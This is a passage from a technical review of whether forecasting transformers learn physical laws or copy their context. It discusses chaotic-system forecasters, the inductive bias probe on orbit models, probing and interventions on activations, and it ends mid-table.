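Over one step, the system stretches the gap ℓ between the latest state and its match by an average factor c. The forecast error is therefore about cℓ, which, like ℓ, shrinks as L^(−1/d), where L is the context length and d is the attractor's dimension. Halving the error takes a context four times as long on a two-dimensional attractor and eight times as long on a three-dimensional one.

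Zhang and Gilpin measured the exponent for each system and found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the measured and predicted values. Their argument covers deterministic systems and systems with a little noise. They leave strongly random processes, such as the random jumps between states in Liu and colleagues' work, to future research.

A falling error curve is weak evidence that LLaMA-2 copies, or for any of the other explanations, because many methods improve as a power of the amount of data. Fitting the correct equation to noisy readings is one example, where the error in each coefficient typically falls as 1/√L. The exponent is more informative, since copying should improve more slowly on attractors of higher dimension. The comparison would have to allow for the error measure, because Liu and colleagues squared the error for deterministic systems, which doubles copying's exponent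 to 2/d.

### Physical statistics from copied data

Nobody can forecast a chaotic system point by point for long, so researchers also check whether a forecast has the right long-run statistics. These include the shape of the attractor, the strength of each frequency (the power spectrum) and the Lyapunov exponent. Matching them seems to be good evidence that a model has learned the dynamics.

A forecast copied from earlier in the series is real data from the system, so it already has roughly the right statistics. Zhang and Gilpin prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run averages from copying approach the true ones as the context grows. With 2,000 points of context, copying reproduced the power spectra of chaotic systems better than Chronos or DynaMix did. A model that copies from a long record is therefore about as likely to match these statistics as one that uses the law, which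 gives a match a likelihood ratio near 1.

The Lyapunov exponent should be the exception, because a forecast that repeats forever has an exponent of zero. But researchers estimate the exponent from a finite series, and a long copied stretch can give a positive estimate. Zhang and Gilpin compared forecasts of 9,488 points made from a context of 512, so each copied stretch had to repeat at least 18 times. The table shows how well the exponents estimated from each forecaster's output correlated with the true values across systems.

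| Statistic | Copying | Chronos | DynaMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal dimension | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

DynaMix did best on the exponent, as one would expect of a model that doesn't repeat itself, but none of the exponent correlations is strong.

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), who developed DynaMix, argue in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* that copying gives a false impression of learned dynamics. On the Lorenz system, whose true Lyapunov exponent is about 0.87, they estimated an exponent of 0.96 for DynaMix's forecast and 0.02 for Chronos's, which repeated a fixed pattern. When the models received only one of the system's three variables, only DynaMix's forecast was chaotic, but both models had the same attractor score (0.02) and forecast error (0.39).

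### Is Chronos really copying?

The claim that a model copies the past has to meet the same standard as the claim that it follows a law. A copying rule that forecasts better than a model may have nothing to do with how the model works. Its lower error proves that their outputs differ. If all the forecasters were tested on the same series, the errors above imply that the copying rule's forecasts differ from Chronos's by at least 0.064 on average, and from Time-MoE's by at least 0.144.

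The evidence for Chronos is more direct. In the 2024 study, Zhang and Gilpin measured how closely the last 30 points of each context resembled an earlier stretch, and found that Chronos forecast better when the resemblance was closer. That alone could mean that some series are easier for any model to forecast, so they made the same comparison for NBEATS, whose accuracy depended significantly less on the resemblance. Chronos also got steadily worse as they made the systems drift over time, which makes old stretches less useful to copy. The copied section is easy to see in a plotted forecast of the Lorenz system.

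This is good evidence that Chronos often does something like copying, but it is correlational, and Chronos doesn't only copy. With short contexts, Chronos forecasts better than the copying rule, perhaps because it can continue a recent trend. Zhang and Gilpin also cut the context into pieces and shuffled all but the last. With long enough contexts, Chronos still forecast better than it did from the last piece alone, so it uses information about which values are common as well as which sequence came next.

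Copying can also explain why Chronos's forecasts of the Lorenz variables x and y usually have the same sign, as the true values do, even though Chronos forecasts each variable separately. Zhang and Gilpin suggested that Chronos models y internally while it forecasts x, which would be closer to physics. But if the closest matches for x and y come from the same moment in the context, copying what followed each match will also usually produce forecasts with the same sign.

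A stricter test would be to edit the stretch of context that Chronos appears to copy and check whether its forecast changes to match. In the series 1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 3, 2, for example, changing the 5 to a 9 changes the copying rule's forecast from 5 to 9. Zhang and Gilpin also note that copying resembles what induction heads do, which are circuits in transformers that repeat what followed an earlier token, but supporting that comparison requires evidence from inside the model.

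### Models that drift to the average

TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt fail in a different way. Their forecasts of chaotic systems tend to lose their oscillations and settle near the mean.

For TimesFM and Time-MoE, Zhang and Gilpin blame training on squared error. If the next reading is equally likely to be 1 or −1, predicting either value gives an average squared error of 2, while predicting 0 always gives 1, so the best forecast under this measure is a value that never occurs. Chronos instead learns probabilities for a set of discrete values, which makes it more likely to produce varied, realistic sequences.

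A forecaster can have the right law with a slightly wrong parameter and still lose to copying the past. If it used the logistic map with 3.8 in place of 3.9, its next-step forecasts would be off by up to 0.025, while copying from 500 noise-free readings would typically be off by only a few thousandths. Zhang and Gilpin therefore go too far when they say that a foundation model that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the system's physics. They also draw a more modest conclusion, which losing to copying does support, that such a model isn't making full use of its context.

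### DynaMix and states outside the context

DynaMix combines ten small recurrent networks and has only about 10,000 parameters. Hemmer and Durstewitz trained it on 34 simulated systems. At each step, it compares its current state with the readings in the context, much as the copying rule does, but it uses the result to weight the networks. The networks then compute the next state, so the forecast can reach states that don't appear in the context.

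Hemmer and Durstewitz tested DynaMix on three oscillators that settle into a repeating loop. They gave it a short context and then started the forecast from states outside the range of that context. In their plots, the forecasts follow the true motion back to the loop. Copying can't do this, because the context doesn't show what happens at those states.

This is better evidence of learned dynamics than any of the long-run statistics. However, all three systems pull nearby states towards a loop, so a model that generally tends to return to familiar values would get part of the answer right. Predicting the speed and direction of the return is harder. The result also doesn't show that DynaMix has found the equations of these oscillators.

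### Models trained on synthetic chaos

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a transformer entirely on synthetic systems. They started from 129 known chaotic systems, altered their parameters, coupled them in pairs and kept the combinations that were still chaotic, which gave about 20,000 new systems. For testing, they set aside 20 of the original systems and all systems derived from them.

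Lai and colleagues designed Panda to process the series in blocks, partly because models that predict one reading at a time tend to copy the past. On about 9,300 unseen systems, Panda had lower errors than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. It also beat a version of Chronos further trained on the same synthetic systems, so its training data can't fully explain its advantage. Lai and colleagues call copying useful for reproducing long-run statistics, but they designed Panda for short-term accuracy. Their main comparison doesn't include the copying rule.

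The Panda and DynaMix papers rank the two models differently, partly because they compare forecasts of different lengths. Lai and colleagues' main comparison in the Panda paper covers 128 steps. Hemmer and Durstewitz, in the DynaMix paper, found the models about equal over 10 steps and DynaMix far better over 10,000. They also point out that Panda's training included variations of the systems they tested.

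*ChaosNexus* (2025), another foundation model for chaotic systems, adds a training penalty when the distribution of forecast states differs from the true one. Without the penalty, its long forecasts drift away from the attractor. The penalty improves the forecasts, but it also means that reproducing the attractor's shape is weaker evidence that the model has learned a law, because the model is trained directly to match that shape.

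Zhang and Gilpin call for tests that copying can't pass, such as inferring a hidden parameter or predicting a kind of behaviour absent from the context. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) includes such a test, on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda was accurate for several cycles but not in the long term. Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, had limited accuracy even in the short term. Both models also failed on long forecasts when the food chain was not at risk of collapse, so collapse alone doesn't explain their failures.

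### Choosing the rivals

A simpler rule is a useful comparison if it receives the same context as the model, predicts something different from the law on some inputs, and could plausibly produce the result taken as evidence for the law.

| Rival rule | Forecast | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The latest reading | Any series that changes quickly |
| Average | The mean of the context | Oscillations that are still predictable |
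| Seasonal naive | The reading one cycle earlier | Cycles of varying length |
| Linear autoregression | A weighted sum of recent readings | Systems whose response isn't proportional |
| Context parroting | What followed the closest match | States outside the context |
| Simplex projection | An average of what followed several close matches | States outside the context |

The law and a copying rule can give different forecasts for the logistic map. Once the map has settled, its readings stay between about 0.095 and 0.975. If an investigator ends the context with a reading of 0.05, which is outside that range, the law gives 3.9 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.185. A rule that finds the closest single past reading and copies what followed it would pick one near 0.095 and forecast about 0.335.

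Liu and colleagues considered adding arbitrary final readings to map what LLaMA-2 had learned, but objected that this would make the series incorrect. The objection is reasonable because a model might treat the final reading of 0.05 as an error and ignore it. Adding a few earlier jumps to ordinary values would show that the series is sometimes disturbed, without giving the model an example near 0.05 to copy.

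A forecast close to 0.185 would not rule out an older method, published by Farmer and Sidorowich in 1987, that fits a straight line to what followed the nearest past states. Extending that line from 0.095 down to 0.05 gives about 0.193. The investigator would need forecasts accurate to a few thousandths to distinguish this method from the law.

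## Testing whether an orbit forecaster has learned Newton's law

Planetary orbits raise the same difficulty as the logistic map. Kepler described the shape and timing of orbits in the early seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with a force. For a single planet, the two theories give the same forecasts, so a network that forecasts orbits well could be using either theory or neither. One possible test is to retrain the network on a new task that is easy with Newton's law, such as calculating the force on the planet.

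### Kepler's solution and Newton's

In Kepler's account, a planet moves along an ellipse with its star at one focus. A forecaster can fit the ellipse to past positions and then work out how far along it the planet will be. If P is the period, e the eccentricity (0 for a circle) and t the time since the closest approach to the star, Kepler's equation gives an angle E:

2πt/P = E − e·sin E

The planet's position can then be found without calculating any forces: x = a(cos E − e) and y = b·sin E, measured from the star along the axes of the ellipse, where a and b are half the ellipse's length and width.

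In Newton's account, the star's gravity accelerates the planet by GM/r² towards the star, where M is the star's mass, r is the distance and G is a constant. Over a short time step Δt, this gives

**r**(n+1) ≈ 2**r**(n) − **r**(n−1) − GM·Δt²·**r**(n)/r(n)³

This formula corresponds to the pendulum's recurrence because both use only the latest two positions, and Kepler's ellipse corresponds to the fitted sine wave.

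Some orbits are consistent with more than one force law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a force that grows in proportion to distance. If both forces equal 1 at distance 1, an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle with the same timing under either law. A different starting state distinguishes the two laws, as with the oscillator's two candidate equations. If the object starts from rest at distance 2, its acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the other law. After 0.4 units of time, the distances under the two laws differ by about 0.14. With a measurement error of 0.1, averaging the measurements from nine such releases would identify the right law about 98% of the time.

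Elongated orbits remove this ambiguity because the second force puts the star at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus. A varied set of orbits therefore contains enough information to identify the inverse-square law. But a network trained on them could still forecast by fitting ellipses.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The planets had masses from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's and orbited at average distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

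Each training sequence listed the positions in one system at regular intervals, a week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest. Vafa and colleagues divided the range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins and replaced each coordinate with the number of its bin. The transformer processed these numbers as tokens, like the pieces of words in a language model, and learned to predict the next ones. The training set contained 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens.

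The forecasts had an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of persistence, which repeats the latest position. At 100 steps, it was about 1,000 times lower. Persistence is a weak baseline, and Vafa and colleagues did not test a rule that copies the planet's previous orbit. But such a rule can't explain all of the forecasts, because a weekly sequence covers less than 20 years and a planet at 42 AU takes more than a century to complete an orbit.

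Gravity between planets is so weak that Vafa and colleagues left it out of their simulator, which let them solve Kepler's equation for each planet instead of computing forces step by step. A network that reproduced this procedure would therefore never calculate a force. Failing to find forces in a network is good evidence that it doesn't use Newton's method, but the network could still be following a correct theory of orbits.

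### How the inductive bias probe works

Many functions can fit a small set of examples, and a learning system's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn from them. Vafa and colleagues treat the pretrained transformer as such a system. Fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small dataset D, produces a prediction function m_D. If the transformer has learned to organise orbits by their physical state, it should learn functions of that state easily.

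The simplest version of the probe applies to systems with a finite number of states. The investigator assigns each state a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tunes the network on some inputs with these labels, and examines its predictions for other inputs. Repeating this with many random assignments gives two scores:

R-IB = probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction

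In the language of strings with an even number of 1s, the strings 0 and 11 share a state, so a network whose predictions depend only on the state should always give them the same label. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 0 would have a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Orbits have continuous states, so exact matches are too much to expect. The probe instead measures how similar the predictions for two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ are across all the datasets:

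I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −mean over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

The general definition first allows a simple function to convert one prediction into the other, but the orbit experiment leaves this out. The next step is to calculate the same quantity, I*, for an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state and learns from the same datasets. The inductive bias towards the state is then

IB(s₁, s₂) = mean of I(xᵢ, xⱼ) over pairs with s₁ ≤ I*(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ s₂

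If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, plotting IB against I* gives a diagonal line.

Suppose, for example, that two windows of pendulum readings, A and B, both end with 0 and 0.5, but that a pea struck the pendulum earlier in window B. Their final states are identical, so the oracle always gives them the same prediction and I* is 0. If a network fine-tuned separately on three datasets predicts 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 for A but 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 for B, the squared differences are 0, 0.16 and 0.16, and I is −0.107. The network has treated the windows differently because of readings that no longer matter. The probe doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, since a few examples may leave several reasonable answers.

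The state of each orbit was six numbers giving the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Vafa and colleagues created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were linear functions of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. The plotted results lay far from the diagonal. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

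### The probe on a lattice and on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two systems with discrete states. In the lattice problem, a marker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
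| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

The pretrained transformer's most likely next move was always legal on the lattice and legal 99.9% of the time in Othello. The lattice result is less impressive than it looks, because staying put is always legal there.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped states by their legal next moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the lattice, for example, all allow the same three moves. The predictions supported this idea. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. A network trained to predict the next move seems to have learned the distinctions that matter for that move better than it learned other distinctions.

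However, a network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the state from pretraining. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which player had more pieces on the board, pretraining raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. The answer depends only on the board, so pretraining helped with a function of the state, even though it had not raised either of the transformer's Othello scores. Across the five types of network in the study, those with better probe scores did tend to do better on such tasks.

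### Five force formulas

The probe's result on orbits is hard to picture, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. They first used the eight planets of our solar system, giving the model the true force at 1% of the positions. In the paper's plots, the predicted arrows often have the wrong length or direction. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states was accurate.

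They then fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each, plus two labelled positions from each of 1,000 test systems. They used symbolic regression to find out what law the predictions followed, applying it to five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each. The candidate formulas could include the distance r and the masses m₁ and m₂. The paper's notation and sampling ranges imply that m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's, both in solar masses. The last column of the table follows from those ranges.

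| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor | Behaviour over the sampled systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | ignores the planet's mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | constant to within 0.001% |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | swings rapidly as m₁ changes |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | swings rapidly and is often negative |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | ignores the distance and the planet's mass |

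When the same search ran on the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law, m₁m₂/r², in all five samples. The search therefore worked, but the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law closely enough for the search to find it. Lemos and colleagues had recovered the law from a network, but they had built much of Newton's mechanics into that network.

The experiment doesn't support Vafa and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples are random draws from the same 5,000 test positions, and a single fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, made all the predictions. By the triangle inequality, two formulas that both fit that function closely must also agree closely with each other. These formulas vary in unrelated ways, so at most one of them can be a good fit.

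A more likely explanation is that none of the formulas fits. Symbolic regression returns its best-scoring formula even when it fits poorly, and when the predictions follow no short rule, a slightly different sample can produce a completely different formula. The paper gives no error for the formulas or for the predicted force sizes, so readers can't check how well they fit. The second formula is practically a constant, as a search might return when it finds no usable pattern.

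The training target may have made matters worse, because fine-tuning minimised the squared error of forces that differed enormously in size. The force on a planet of a thousandth of a solar mass, orbiting a heavy star at 0.3 AU, is roughly 900,000 times the force on a typical planet in the dataset. An error of 1% of the largest force would be thousands of times the typical force, yet it would add little to the total squared error. The network could therefore have fitted a few extreme planets and produced nearly arbitrary values for the rest. The oracle avoids this problem because it averages true forces from similar states.

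### What the positions reveal about mass and force

The bins cause another difficulty. The calculations in this subsection use the published settings and are not results that Vafa and colleagues report.

The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its acceleration is not, so a planet of a thousandth of a solar mass and one ten thousand times lighter would follow almost the same orbit. The planet's mass affects the positions mainly by making the star move slightly. Jupiter, whose mass is close to the top of the sampled range, displaces the Sun by about 0.005 AU, only about a third of the width of a bin (100/7,000 AU, or about 0.014 AU). For most of the simulated planets, even a forecaster that applied Newton's law perfectly could not work out the force from the positions alone. The oracle did not have to infer the masses because it received them as input.

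The two labelled positions from each test system partly make up for this. Multiplying a labelled force by r² gives the constant Gm₁m₂ for that system, and dividing that constant by r² at any other position on the orbit gives the force there. In one example from the paper, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ where r² is 728.3, so the constant is 0.0212. At the last position in the sequence, where r² is 656.5, the force must be 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. But the fine-tuned transformer doesn't receive the labels along with the positions. It would have to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems in its parameters during fine-tuning.

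That example comes from a smaller experiment with the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did receive the labels in the prompt. Each model got ten labelled forces per system but wasn't told they were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. Mass can't explain those failures. However, the test covered only five systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

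Mass can't explain the poor force arrows for the solar system either. Vafa and colleagues rescaled those forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also ran a control experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass orbiting their common centre of gravity. The lighter body moves further from the centre, so the positions determine the ratio of the masses. The probe's results were almost the same as before, and they remained poor in an easier version meant to help the network with constants such as mass. Symbolic regression returned m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong but at least rises with one of the masses and falls with distance.

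Even in the control, the positions don't always determine the total mass. If two bodies with a combined mass of 0.01 suns are 20 AU apart, gravity bends their relative path by only about three bins in 500 weeks.

The bins also make Newton's method a poor way to forecast the weekly sequences. The method depends on the change in velocity between steps, x(n+1) − 2x(n) + x(n−1), which is at most about one bin for the Earth, 0.04 bins for Jupiter and 0.001 for Neptune. Rounding each position to the nearest bin can alter this quantity by up to two bins, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the force from three successive positions. An accurate forecaster has to combine many positions, and fitting an ellipse is a natural way to do that. At six-month steps, the change in velocity rises to 25 bins for Jupiter but is still below one for Neptune.

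### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning damages the representation it is meant to test. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which predicts the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations and leaves the network unchanged. The table gives results for 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

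| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the pretrained network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

A linear probe can thus recover information about the force from the pretrained network that it can't get from the raw inputs. Most of that information is missing from the fully fine-tuned network's predictions. Internò and colleagues also found that, among the neurons fine-tuning changed most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. They attribute the loss to narrow data. Every orbit in the solar-system dataset has the same star, so the network can reduce its error there without keeping a general representation of gravity.

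This is a good explanation for the poor force arrows, but not for the five formulas. For those, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses.

The two groups are also testing different claims. Vafa and colleagues define inductive bias by what the network learns from new data. If fine-tuning erases useful information about speed and distance, the network does generalise badly from a few examples of force, whatever it contained beforehand. The replication undermines the further inference that the original forecaster had no information about force. The formulas describe only the fine-tuned network, which can differ greatly from the original.

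Internò and colleagues, by contrast, overstate their result when they describe it as recovering Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation in force. The formula that symbolic regression found for their probe is 1/r² plus a term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in the true law the masses multiply 1/r². They also didn't compare the trained network with an untrained one, which did almost as well as a trained one in the earlier experiment on four-state sequences. As with the LSTM's snow estimate, the forecast may not depend on what the probe reads.

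Their work on other systems shows that fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. Networks trained to simulate a supernova made poor predictions, and linear probes recovered almost nothing about the internal energy of the gas. Yet fine-tuning a whole network gave a correlation of 0.71 with that energy. The network had probably learned the energy during fine-tuning, so a network that passes an adaptation test needs to be compared with one that had no pretraining.

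### Bins that scramble space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested LLaMA-2, accept that the orbit transformer failed and try to find out why. They start with how the transformer represents the bins. Each bin is a token, represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

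In the network released by Vafa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of each embedding's entries that gave the coordinate it represented. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y. When they used these fits to plot a circular orbit, the orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate gravity.

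The map is poor, but this argument doesn't account for the accuracy of the network's forecasts. With bins spread evenly over 100 AU, an R² of 0.86 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, and the actual forecasts were far more precise. Later layers must therefore recover accurate positions from the embeddings, perhaps nonlinearly, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is possible. The scrambled map may have made a force law harder to learn, but it can't have made accurate positions unavailable.

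To study how such maps form, they trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The shortfall in the map's quality followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^1.33

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers brought little benefit. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser forecasts, and the best compromise depends on the amount of data.

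Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to errors that build up as the network's forecasts become its next inputs. Bins limit this buildup by restricting each output to a fixed set of values, while a continuous forecast can drift until the planet falls into its star or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when the training set was large, as in the original experiment.

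### Long contexts and short ones

Continuous coordinates and noise alone did not lead to Newton's solution. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. They used a simplified dataset with one planet per system, a fixed star with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2. With linear probes, they looked for two sets of quantities inside the trained networks. The first set was the size of the force and its x and y components. The second was the ellipse's half-length and half-width, and a vector that points towards the closest approach and grows with the eccentricity.

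| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. At intermediate context lengths, the scores moved gradually from one pattern to the other.

Longer contexts also gave more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues suggest that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two positions, just as averaging many measurements reduces error. If so, choosing between these networks by forecast error would have meant picking the one that represents force less precisely.

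The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" claim more than the probes establish, however. An R² of 0.9 is still high, so each network contains a good deal of information about both sets of quantities. Some of it may be there simply because the network forecasts well. Rearranging Newton's formula gives the acceleration as

(**r**(n+1) − 2**r**(n) + **r**(n−1))/Δt²

When the time step is short, the components of the force are approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe can therefore read those components from any network that keeps its two latest inputs and its forecast in one layer, even if the network never calculates a force to make the forecast.

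Small errors in position could then account for much of the difference between 0.9 and 0.999. With Δt = 0.2, the formula divides by 0.04, so an error of 0.01 in one outer position becomes an error of 0.25 in the acceleration. At a distance of 1, the acceleration itself is only 1. A network that represented positions slightly less precisely would therefore score noticeably lower on force, even if it worked in fundamentally the same way.

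This can't be the whole explanation, because the two-position network also represents the size of the force precisely, and that size, 1/r², is not a weighted sum of positions. The formula also fails near the star. The tightest, most elongated orbits in the dataset take about 11 steps to complete and come within 0.1 of the star, where the force is 100. No weighted sum of three positions on such an orbit would reproduce that force. The score for the size of the force is therefore the best evidence that the two-position network represents something like Newton's law.

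Fixing the star's mass also makes the result easier to obtain. With GM always equal to 1, two positions are enough to determine the entire future orbit. In the original experiment the star's mass varied tenfold, so a forecaster had to infer it from earlier motion, and accurate forecasts from only two positions would have been impossible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the task by using one time step instead of two, and that their probes can only find quantities somebody thought to look for.

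### Tests that would separate the two solutions

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's mechanism would still work in situations far outside its training data, but they report no such test. A disturbance like the pea would test this. Suppose a planet has been circling a star with GM = 1 at distance 1, and a collision raises its speed by 10%. Its new orbit reaches out to a distance of 1.53. After two positions on the new orbit, a network that relies only on the latest two should forecast the orbit correctly. An ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would still be nearly the old circle. If the long-context network also forecast the new orbit, the Keplerian label would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

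It is also unknown whether the two-position network would do well on the inductive bias probe. Liu and colleagues looked for force inside their networks, while Vafa and colleagues measured how well a network learned force from a few examples. A network could pass one test and fail the other, as the replication by Internò and colleagues suggests.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) combined forecasting and adaptation. They trained similar transformers with 7,000 bins on pairs of bodies drawn from the same range of masses, which makes the masses easier to infer. Some versions had an extra training task, such as predicting the force, the energy or the angular momentum (a conserved quantity that depends on the masses and on how fast the line between the bodies sweeps out area). Another task was to predict how the network's own representation of a body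 would change as the body moved.

After this training, Christou and colleagues adapted each network to predict force from 25 labelled positions per orbit, then tested it, without further fitting, on orbits with a different eccentricity or a star of different mass. This is a stricter test than filling in the rest of a partly labelled orbit, because a network can't pass it by memorising one constant per system. They report that training on changes in representation helped some networks predict the direction of the force in the new orbits. Direction is easier to predict than magnitude because the force always points towards the star, and a correct direction doesn't show whether the predicted force follows an inverse-square law.

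Christou and colleagues found that training the forecaster to predict angular momentum improved its orbit forecasts, even though the component that made this prediction was not used to generate them. But they also found that a better estimate of a physical quantity, or of the acceleration at one moment, did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

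## Finding which rule the network computes inside

Even if a probe can read the force on a planet from a network's activations, the network may not use that force to make its forecast. To support the claim that it does, an investigator has to change something inside the network and predict how the output will respond.

### From a list of methods to a test

The investigator first lists the methods that could produce the observed forecasts. Each method computes at least one intermediate, a quantity that is neither an input nor the output. The useful intermediates are those that only one listed method needs. For the pendulum, the two-reading sine fit needs an amplitude, but the recurrence does not.

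The investigator then trains a probe to predict this quantity from the network's activations. If the probe works, the investigator intervenes by editing the activations to encode a different value, then checks whether the output changes as the method requires.

After readings of 0 and 0.5, the sine fit gives an amplitude of 1 and a forecast of 0.866. If the investigator changes the stored amplitude to 2 but not the phase, a network that uses the fit should forecast 1.732. A network that uses the recurrence should still forecast 0.866, as long as the edit doesn't disturb the stored readings. Changing the inputs could not have distinguished these two methods.

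### Why a readable quantity may be unused

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark first tried this approach on a simpler problem. A transformer is given pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with a different w in each sequence, and has to predict y for a new x. It could compute w as an intermediate step, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the first pair is x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, and the new x is 0.75. The network could divide 0.2 by 0.5 to get w = 0.4, then multiply by 0.75 to get 0.3. Or it could divide 0.75 by 0.5 to get 1.5, then multiply 0.2 by 1.5, which also gives 0.3.

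Finding w with a probe is therefore informative, but it doesn't prove that the network uses w to make its predictions. The network may hold w without any later layer using it, or the probe may be recovering w from some other quantity that the network stores. For instance, if a pendulum network stores the angle θ, a linear probe can read sin θ from it almost perfectly on swings below 0.2 radians, because the two are nearly equal there. Oublal and colleagues separate what knowledge a model encodes from why it makes a prediction, and they regard explanations of what it encodes as typically correlational.

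A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may store the quantity in a form the probe can't read. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also looked for combinations of powers of w and found that a few of their 25 networks stored w in quadratic form. When they tried to set w to 0.5 in those networks, some outputs corresponded to 0.5 and others to −0.5, which has the same square.

Setting w to 0.5 worked fully in 4 of the 25 networks, partly in 5 and not at all in 16, a poor success rate for such a simple rule. But a network may still use w even if the intervention fails, since the edit may leave a second copy of w unchanged or damage other information.

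### Three ways to advance an oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained 25 small transformers on undamped oscillators. The networks had one to five layers and between 2 and 32 numbers in each hidden state. Each series had its own frequency and time step and contained 65 pairs of position and velocity. The network had to predict the next pair.

If the state is the pair (x, v), its rate of change is A·(x, v), where A is the matrix

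A = [0, 1; −ω², 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. They considered three numerical methods, each of which builds a different matrix from A and the time step Δt.

| Method | How it advances the state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Combines several past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | Adds up terms in rising powers of the time step, then stops | (AΔt)³ |
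| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the latest state by one exact matrix | e^(AΔt) |

Suppose ω is 1 and the oscillator starts at rest at position 1. The matrix exponential gives the exact next position, cos(Δt). A Taylor expansion up to the cubic term gives 1 − Δt²/2, because in this case the cubic term affects only the velocity.

| Time step | Matrix exponential | Cubic Taylor step |
|---|---|---|
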